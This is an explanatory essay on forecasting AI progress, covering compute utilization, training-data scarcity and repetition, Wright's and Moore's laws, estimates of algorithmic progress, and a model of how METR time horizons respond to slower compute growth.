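The largest training runs are still below the lower threshold of 2 × 10^28 operations. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) estimates that GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27, about a twentieth of that. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 and forecasts runs of 2 × 10^28 by 2028. If that is right, and companies do not change their methods, utilization figures from today's clusters will soon be too high. Like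 the cap in the worked case, this bottleneck lies almost entirely beyond the range of past runs.

### When to adjust for cluster overhead

A forecast that starts from chips or money has to include utilization. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* does this correctly. It starts from the speed of about 200,000 chips, assumes three months at 40% utilization and gets 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Subtracting idle time again when using a scaling law to turn those operations into a loss would count it twice.

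According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to need 400,000. If the type of chip and the length of the run stay the same, four times as many chips perform four times as many operations only if utilization stays constant. If output per chip falls as it did for Llama 3, the number of operations rises 3.6 times, and if it falls at the rate Fernandez and colleagues measured, 3.2 times. With the exponent of 0.05, the loss falls by 6.7%, 6.3% and 5.6% in these three cases. Cluster overhead of this size therefore has a large effect on the budget but a much smaller one on the predicted loss.

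A forecaster who starts from the number of operations should leave out cluster overhead and count only the model's own arithmetic in training steps that the developers kept. A log of everything the chips did would also include recalculated results and work lost in crashes, which don't improve the model.

A curve fitted directly to loss and spending already reflects past hardware utilization. It needs adjusting only if utilization changes, for example when training runs become so large that data movement limits their speed.

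Large clusters can also affect the law itself. Engineers can keep more chips busy by processing more tokens in each step, but beyond some point the model learns less from the extra tokens. Utilization then stays high, but each operation improves the model less than the law predicts. Meta kept the number of tokens per step constant when it doubled Llama 3's cluster, and accepted the two-point drop in MFU. If a company instead raises the number too far, a forecaster has to correct the predicted loss even if the count of operations is right.

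## Does the law still hold when training data runs short?

The compute law assumes that the supply of text grows with the budget. With Hoffmann's exponents, each tenfold increase in compute calls for about 3.5 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team estimated the data term, B × D^(−β), from training runs that used each piece of text about once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that the law's predictions may not hold when models are trained on the same text many times. Scarce data is therefore a bottleneck that a forecaster has to subtract separately, like the cap in the worked case.

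Part of the effect follows from the loss formula. If the dataset stops growing and companies enlarge only the model, the model-size term shrinks towards zero but the data term stays the same. At the best split of compute between model size and data, the model-size term makes up β/(α+β) of the loss above the floor, or about 45%, so even an enormous model could only approach a 45% reduction. With ample data, about 50 times as much compute would achieve that reduction, which would take less than three years if compute grows fourfold a year.

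### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of the text supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After simulating the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated the raw stock at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text without hurting the model much. Then they multiplied the stock by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once.

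The estimated effective stock of training text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already includes repetition, so a forecaster who plans for four passes over 300 trillion tokens counts the repeats twice. The stock of distinct, usable text is closer to 60 to 100 trillion tokens.

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032, because other researchers had found that there was more usable text. Carefully filtered web text can be better training data than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and models tolerate some repetition, which raised it another two to five times. The date moves up to 2027 if companies train on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per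 parameter, which they may do because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, found that datasets were growing 2.7-fold a year and that public text could plausibly run out before 2027.

The 2028 date still looks reasonable. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^27 operations, roughly the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, needs about 58 trillion tokens. That is a fifth of the effective stock, but nearly all of the distinct text if the low estimate is right. A run of 2 × 10^28 operations, the size forecast for 2028, would need about 260 trillion tokens, which is most of the effective stock.

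Limited data may already be reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says it is doing so somewhat, but gives no measurement. The gains have not stopped, since OpenAI's pretraining loss improved greatly up to GPT-6.2.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff's team trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the same text. In one set of experiments, they held compute fixed and varied the amount of distinct text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once.

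To predict such results, they replaced the number of tokens in the loss formula with an equivalent number of fresh tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the team estimated it at about 15. With that value, four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.7U fresh tokens, and sixteen passes to one pass over 10.5U. The equivalent can't exceed 16U, regardless of the number of passes.

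Under this formula, an extra pass may not help, but it can't make the model worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that it can. They limited models to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. With standard settings, adding passes or parameters eventually raised the loss because the models overfitted, meaning that they fitted the training text at the expense of new text. Muennighoff's team had also seen this, but removed most of the overfitted runs before estimating the formula. Harmful repetition was therefore mostly missing from the corrected law's sample, a gap much like the original law's.

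Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, filled the gap with a separate penalty. Their law counts every repeated token as fresh in the data term and then adds a cost for overfitting. In its simplest form the cost is:

extra loss = P × R × N / U

P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters, so repetition is more harmful when a large model has little text. To test the law, the team used each formula to choose a model for the same budget, then trained the models. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the best choice under the original law was 700 million parameters and ten passes. Under a fuller version of the new law, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model's loss was about 0.14 lower.

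Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect of repeating data directly by training matching models on fresh text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one after about five and a half passes, compared with about 25 under Muennighoff's formula. Loss was also much higher when a model went through the same chunk of text several times in a row before moving on than when the same number of passes was spread out.

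### The same compute with fresh and repeated text

A model with 300 million parameters that trains on 6 billion tokens uses about 1.1 × 10^19 operations. The tokens can all be fresh, or the model can read a smaller dataset several times. The table uses the constants that Hoffmann's team published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7) and compares the original law with two corrections. The first is Muennighoff's formula. The second is Chai and Xiong's fitted cost of repetition:

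extra loss in bits per byte = 0.0203 × (R × N / U)^1.07

At four bytes per token, one bit per byte equals about 2.8 units of loss in the original law.

| Training text | Original law | With Muennighoff's formula | With Chai and Xiong's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens, read once | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| 1.5 billion tokens, read 4 times | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.01 |
| 375 million tokens, read 16 times | 2.97 | 3.07 | 3.78 |

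The original law gives the same loss in every row because it counts only the total number of tokens. For four passes, ignoring repetition causes an error of about 1% or less. For sixteen passes, the two corrections disagree widely. The last column is only a rough guide because it combines results from different datasets, but it suggests that the fifteen repeats barely lower the loss. A single pass over the 375 million tokens, using a sixteenth of the compute, would give a loss of 3.86.

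Better training methods can ease this bottleneck. One is stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero to discourage overfitting. Lovelace's team found that raising it to ten times the standard value cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%. That would bring the 3.78 in the table down to about 3.2, if nothing else changed. Kim's team used even stronger weight decay and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their result, even with unlimited compute.

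Nearly all of these experiments used models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than current ones, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in frontier models.

### Better data and substitutes for text

Filtering can make each remaining token more useful. If a filter doubles the value of every token in the example, the data term falls by 18%, and the loss on fresh text drops from 2.97 to 2.84. If the filter also removes three quarters of the text, the developer has to train on the rest four times, which raises the loss by only 0.02 to 0.03. With a stricter filter that requires sixteen passes, the repetition could raise the loss far more than the filtering lowers it.

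The blog post *Pretraining progress is mostly data* raises the same concern, since aggressive filtering can force a developer to train on the remaining data dozens of times. Its experiments used small models, which benefit a lot from better data because they have little capacity to waste, so large models may gain less.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that performance gains increasingly come from improving existing datasets rather than collecting more data. Its main example is Olmo 3, whose developers focused on removing duplicates and selecting good text. A version with 32 billion parameters competes with far larger models on several benchmarks. However, Olmo 3 scores 78% on a mathematics competition charted in the report, compared with 93% for Grok 4. The models also differ in much more than their data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

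Developers can also add other kinds of data. Muennighoff's team found that they could replace up to half of the text with computer code without hurting performance on language tasks, which doubles the supply. Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more, but it is uncertain how much models would learn from them.

Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could in principle be unlimited. It works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In its report, Stanford HAI finds good evidence that synthetic data helps in the later stages of training. It has not yet proved a full substitute for human text in pretraining, according to The Living Library's account of the same report.

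Reinforcement learning goes furthest in replacing scarce text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions to train its reasoning model R1, which generated trillions of tokens while practising on them. Making up for a shortage of text this way mostly takes more compute, because models have to produce each attempt and something has to check it.

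After pretraining, repeating data can work better than adding more. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on worked examples of reasoning, many passes over 200 examples improved its reasoning more than a single pass over a much larger set, with the same number of training steps. The pretraining results on repetition therefore don't apply to every stage of training.

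Forethought thinks that the shortage of high-quality text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. The pretraining law can't capture the gains from these techniques, because it predicts how well a model guesses the next token, not how well it solves problems after further training.

### Which curves already include better data

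A team that fits an input law usually trains all its models on the same dataset, so data quality stays constant. A forecaster who extends the law has to add the effect of any later improvement in data, just as they would for a tool introduced after the sample ends.

The time-horizon trend compares models from different years, and each developer used the best data and training methods available at the time. Its slope therefore already includes the gains from better filtering, more code and, recently, reinforcement learning. A forecaster who adds the usual yearly gain from better data to this trend counts that gain twice.

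The same mistake is possible with effective compute, because the newer models used to estimate algorithmic progress usually have better data as well as better methods. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that data quality accounts for a large part of the measured gains. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues, from experience in the field, that better data has mattered far more than most algorithmic changes. If either is right, a forecaster who uses the measured rate of algorithmic progress should not add a separate gain for data.

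Data scarcity needs the opposite adjustment. Most of the time-horizon trend formed while text was plentiful, so the trend includes only whatever slowdown the shortage has already caused in recent models. A forecaster should subtract the effect of any further tightening that new substitutes don't offset.

Data quality may also become harder to improve. Forethought notes that past gains came largely from finding or buying the best human work, and that developers will have to create better examples from scratch once models pass that level. It expects this to cause a one-time slowdown without stopping progress. But training data in many areas has been approaching human expert level for some time, and if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

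## Can a trend over time show what is driving it?

AI companies increased their training compute, datasets, research staff and spending together over the period METR's time-horizon trend covers. The trend alone can't show how much each contributed, which a forecaster needs to know to predict what happens if growth in one of them speeds up or stalls. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well but lead to different predictions once conditions change.

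Suppose performance doubles every year while compute quadruples and research staff grows by half. The formula performance = compute^0.5 fits perfectly, because the square root of four is two. So does performance = staff^1.7, because 1.5^1.7 is also about two. As long as compute and staff keep growing at these rates, both formulas give the same forecast, and more years of data would not help a forecaster choose between them. If compute growth slows to a doubling each year and staff growth stays the same, the compute formula predicts that performance will grow by 41% a year, while the staff formula still predicts 100%.

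### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers have studied this problem in manufacturing for decades. In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an airplane falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law is an input law, with production experience as the input. Moore's law, in its general form, is a time trend in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

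In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose that

cost = B × e^(−m × t)

cumulative production = A × e^(g × t)

where t is the time in years, m is the rate at which cost falls and g is the rate at which cumulative production grows. The second equation gives e^t = (cumulative production / A)^(1/g). Putting this into the first gives

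cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g. The algebra holds even if no one learns from production. Any other quantity that grew exponentially over the same years would also give a power law.

For example, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 41 years of solar panel data. The logarithm of cost fell by 0.121 a year, and the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio of the two rates is 0.38, which matches the exponent the paper estimates directly and means each doubling of cumulative production goes with a 23% fall in cost. The table extends both laws by ten years from a starting cost of 100.

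| Production over the next ten years | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production grows at the old rate | 30 | 30 |
| Cumulative production grows twice as fast on a logarithmic scale | 30 | 9 |
| Annual production stops growing | 30 | 55 |

### Which law forecasts better?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to a given year and checked its forecasts against later costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

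Fitting one formula to both time and cumulative production does not reliably separate their effects when the two rise together. Many different splits between them fit the data almost equally well, and small amounts of noise determine which one the fit produces. Nagy's team tried such a formula, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the team dropped it from the comparison.

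Lafond and colleagues also found similar forecast errors for the two laws across 51 technologies, even though they gave Wright's law the actual future production figures. Part of the reason is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. It can rise so steadily that its effect is hard to distinguish from that of time. For vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 8.5 percentage points for production but only 0.8 for cumulative production.

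A time trend can forecast well without revealing any cause. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for how large the errors of such forecasts tend to be, and it worked well on 53 technologies without using any production data.

Some researchers go further and treat the time trend as fundamental. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that Moore's law is independent of measures of effort such as the number of patents. Earlier work found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where the number of patents per year did not grow exponentially. This is some evidence against Wright's law, but patents are a crude measure of effort because a field can spend more on research without patenting more.

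Lower costs can also cause higher production, because falling prices raise sales. Suppose that costs fall by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production. Demand grows by 5% a year for other reasons, and by another 5% because the product gets cheaper. Production then grows by about 10% a year, and a fitted Wright's law has an exponent of about 0.5. This implies that doubling cumulative production would cut the cost by 29%, even though production has no effect on cost in this example.

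AI has a similar loop, since better models can bring in money that pays for more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in its model of AI progress. Because of the loop, a close fit between compute and performance over time may partly reflect the effect of performance on compute.

### The wartime experiment

To separate the effects of experience and time, researchers need a period when production did not grow steadily and did not depend on price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in US military production during the Second World War. Orders followed military needs, so they rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Ford began making one model of armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the next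 spring. The labour needed per car fell more or less continuously throughout. This suggests that the current rate of production was not the main driver, but cumulative production and time both remain possible drivers.

The researchers therefore tested whether costs fell faster when experience was growing faster. They used 152 monthly series on labour hours, early and late costs for 523 products, and price indices for military contracts. The time trend accounted for 33% of the decline in labour hours, 60% of the decline in product costs and 54% of the decline in contract prices, and experience accounted for most of the rest. If time and experience also contributed about equally to the decline in solar panel costs, doubling the growth of cumulative production would bring the cost after ten years to about 16, between the 30 and the 9 in the table.

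The split is rough. Products differed widely, and in the contract data the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers gave each category its own time trend. "Time" also includes everything they could not measure, such as military research, which grew very fast during the war.

### A steady trend can need a growing effort

Moore's law, in its best-known form, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for over four decades from the early 1970s, despite repeated predictions that it was about to end. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the research effort behind it. They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of the main semiconductor firms and equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers. This number grew 18-fold between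 1971 and 2014. Other ways of counting the industry's spending gave increases of 8-fold to 26-fold.

Bloom's team used a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The growth rate stayed at about 35% a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its old level. It halved about every ten years.

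Moore's law already depended on the number of researchers growing by about 7% a year. A forecaster in 1990 who learned that chipmakers were about to hire many more researchers would have had reason to predict faster progress only if the number was going to grow faster than that. Predicting a speedup from the usual growth would have been double counting.

It is harder to say what would have happened if hiring had stopped, because the steady trend fits two accounts. If research productivity had kept halving every ten years, holding the number of researchers constant after 2014 would have reduced growth from 35% a year to about 17% by 2024. But Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so quickly because research was expanding so quickly. If each discovery makes the next one harder, a smaller research effort would have used up the easy ideas more slowly, and growth would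 have declined more gradually.

### Separating better methods from more compute

AI developers adopted better methods while they were also increasing compute, so estimates of algorithmic progress face the same problem. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known attempt to separate the two. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and added the date to the loss formula:

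L = E + A × N^(−α) × e^(−r × t) + B × D^(−β) × e^(−s × t)

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The new terms reflect an assumption that better methods shrink the two reducible parts of the loss at steady rates r and s over time t. Comparing models of different sizes from the same year helps to show the effect of compute, and comparing models of similar size from different years helps to show the effect of better methods. The team estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

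This method works only if developers' choices of dataset size are unrelated to the quality of their methods. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the two are probably related. A company with excellent methods may lead the field with a modest dataset, while a rival with worse methods has to use far more data. Comparing the two companies makes extra data look less useful than it is, so the estimate of β is too low. The rate of progress in using data is s divided by β, so underestimating β makes progress look too fast.

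Ho's team estimated β at around 0.04, but experiments with fixed methods gave about 0.37, which suggests the team's estimate of progress could be nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two figures may differ for other reasons. The bias could also go the other way if the companies with the most data also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could look like 16.5% or 93%, depending on how data and methods were correlated.

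The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents changed instead, and these predicted the data almost as well. They could not determine from their historical data whether the gain from better methods is constant or grows with compute.

### Gains that grow with compute

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

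Extending these curves to typical 2023 budgets gave a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers. Changing from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's way of dividing compute between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all the other innovations included contributed only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360, compared with the 22,000 that the estimate by Ho's team implies. The first two changes, whose benefit depends on scale, account for 88% of the reconstructed gain in logarithmic terms.

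A made-up example shows how such gains affect a forecast. Suppose that the loss above the floor falls as compute^(−0.10) with an old method and as compute^(−0.15) with a new one. To match the new method at a compute of C, the old one needs C^1.5, so the new method multiplies compute by C^0.5, which is 10 at 100 units and 100 at 10,000 units. If compute quadruples every year, the measured gain doubles and effective compute grows eightfold each year, even if nobody invents anything else.

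A forecaster might read this as fourfold growth in compute and a separate twofold growth from algorithmic progress. The table shows what happens when compute growth changes.

| Yearly growth in compute | Forecast growth in effective compute, with separate drivers | Actual growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times | 1 (no growth) |
| 4 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 16 times | 32 times | 64 times |

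The forecast is right only while compute grows at its old rate. It counts the growth of compute twice, once directly and once as algorithmic progress. A forecaster who expects twice as much research to double the rate of algorithmic progress would predict sixteenfold growth, even though new research contributed nothing to the yearly gain in this example. Raising the twofold rate because new methods work better on larger models would also be double counting, since the measured rate already includes that benefit.

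Forecasting models often treat the drivers as separate. In 2023 Epoch AI forecast the arrival of transformative AI by multiplying independent projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress. Its later economic model, *GATE* (2025), links investment to progress in hardware and software, but reduces algorithmic progress to a single multiplier. *GATE* lists this as a limitation because algorithmic improvements may vary with scale.

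The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach's team considered a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. Their methods seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because the saving stays at a factor of two. Multiplying the gains from separate inventions can also overstate progress. The individual gains from the changes the team tested multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9 because their benefits overlapped.

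There is good evidence that compute growth doesn't explain everything. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Because the target stayed the same, larger training runs can't account for this gain. Gundlach's estimate also extrapolates by several orders of magnitude from models with at most 29 million parameters, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Both kinds of gain are probably substantial, but the share of each is very uncertain.

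### What would separate the drivers

The war was useful because production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. For AI, Whitfill suggests looking for something that changes compute without changing algorithm quality. A sudden chip shortage that affected only some developers might come close, unless those developers moved researchers to efficiency work.

Developers often train several sizes of a model with nearly the same methods, as with Llama and Qwen, so differences between the sizes mostly reflect compute. If a newer generation performs better than the previous one at equal compute, the gain mostly reflects better methods and data.

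Deliberate experiments are the most reliable option. A researcher can train models with an old method and a new one, each at several levels of compute. If the new method reduces the compute needed threefold at every level, further progress depends on new inventions. If the saving grows from threefold to tenfold as compute increases, part of the measured progress comes from scale. Testing this at frontier scale is expensive, because the developer has to spend as much as a frontier model costs on a method it already expects to be worse.

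Such experiments measure how much a method helps, but not how much research it took to find. To estimate that, forecasters need to know how research output responds to staff, experiment compute and AI help, but these inputs have also been growing together. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

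## What happens to the trend if compute grows more slowly?

A forecaster who expects compute to grow more slowly than it did over the period covered by METR's time-horizon trend should predict slower growth in the time horizon than the trend implies. The data behind the trend don't include the expected slowdown, so this adjustment doesn't count it twice. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate the size of the adjustment in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, growth in the time horizon slows in the same proportion as growth in compute.

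### Two facts and two equations

The model starts from two observations ("stylised facts"). METR's time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and the compute AI companies use for research and development also grew at a constant rate. This compute includes final training runs and experiments, but not serving customers. The team estimated it for OpenAI from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how busy it kept them.

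An equation links the time horizon to effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the gain from algorithmic progress, and F is some smooth function. A second equation, which comes from the economics of growth, describes how research produces better methods:

increase in A per year = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute. λ sets how strongly research responds to more experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes the role of β easier to see:

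growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

The better the methods already are, the more experiments it takes to improve them by another 10%. The equation has no term for researchers because, in the model, progress depends on having enough chips to test ideas.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

When experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at a constant level. If A grew faster than that, A^β would outpace E^λ and progress would slow down. If it grew more slowly, progress would speed up. The two terms balance when

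growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of this adjustment takes only months. The horizon responds to both training compute and better methods:

growth of horizon = r × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here r is the responsiveness of the horizon to effective compute. If companies always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total. Combining the equations then gives

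growth of horizon = r × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, so r must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. If r stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months. Halving here is on a logarithmic scale, for example from fourfold growth a year to twofold.

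The team estimates r at about 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the whole multiplier about 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year and doubles in just under seven months, close to the trend METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

On these figures, about half of the horizon's growth comes from better methods. If compute growth halved but methods kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would rise from 7 months to only 9.4 months.

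### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check whether r is constant, the team compared models of different sizes within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If r is constant, plotting log horizon against log compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. The team ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

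A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with an R² of 0.906 (a perfect fit would be 1). But horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had little data for its size. To correct for this, the team used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss, then replaced its actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached that loss. This raised the R² to 0.949.

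The evidence is modest because it comes from two families and some flattening remains after the correction. It also bears only on r. Methods stay the same within each family, so the test can't show whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by multiplying projected compute growth by OpenAI's past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. They based the compute projection up to 2030 on OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate, and that after 2030 total compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

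The projected horizon at 50% reliability reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, it reaches that length seven years later than under the old trend.

Later milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time goes from seven months to 14 at the start of 2028, a milestone that is still four doublings away at that point arrives 28 months late. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so reaching the same task length at 80% takes another two to two and a half doublings and adds 14 to 18 months to the delay.

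The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data would make the delays longer. An alternative version, in which r falls as compute grows, fitted the data slightly better and put the one-week milestone seven years late instead of two. With diminishing returns, each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, and that extra compute takes longer to arrive when growth is slower.

### Researchers and the split of compute

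Leaving research labour out of the equation for ideas rules out a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. In the model, extra researchers, whether people or AI systems, achieve nothing without extra experiment compute. The team acknowledges that other researchers dispute this assumption, and that the model would stop working if such a loop began.

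An appendix adds labour by replacing E with a mixture, E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers. Even with α at 0.67, which gives labour two thirds of the weight, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% when labour is left out. A seven-month doubling time then becomes just under 13 months instead of 14. Labour makes so little difference because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute, so it contributed little to past growth.

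That conclusion holds only if research labour grows no faster than companies can hire. On the same figures, labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. No company could hire that fast, but AI systems that do research might add labour at that rate.

In the model, the split between training and experiments is also fixed, but a company could change it. The team cites an estimate that training uses about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. If the total only doubled each year, OpenAI could still quadruple its training compute for three years by raising training's share to 20%, 40% and then 80%. By the model's formula, horizon growth would fall by about a third in the first two years instead of by half. In the third year it would fall by more than half, because experiment compute would shrink.

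### What has happened since

Compute has so far grown about as fast as before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold growth a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. These totals include computing for customers, so they are only a rough guide to research compute.

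Time horizons have grown much faster than projected. If the old ratio between the growth rates of time horizons and compute still held, compute would have to grow about 15-fold a year to produce the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found.

Changes in METR's tasks may explain some of the gap, but progress has sped up on other measures of capability too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several of them around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. METR later investigated Anthropic and found that its models' scores on a capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI. Faster growth in experiment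 compute could still have contributed. But if METR is right, most of the speed-up came from an input that the main model leaves out.

The projected dates now look much too late. At the current pace, the horizon would reach one month by about September 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute starts. The version with diminishing returns does worse, since it delays the one-week milestone by seven years and public models already have horizons of up to 27 hours.

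None of this tests the central claim, because compute growth has not yet slowed. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, gives a different reason to expect slower progress. It predicted that in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending, horizon growth would slow from about tenfold a year. In November the rate was still about tenfold.

If the new, faster growth depends on compute as much as the old growth did, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months, roughly the pace of 2019 to 2025. If much of the faster growth comes from AI systems doing research, the slowdown would be smaller.

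### How long compute can keep growing

OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% within five years.

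The two companies may have less time than that. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world total also settles at 2.5-fold growth, the companies would reach 80% in about three years. Chip sales show hints of slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

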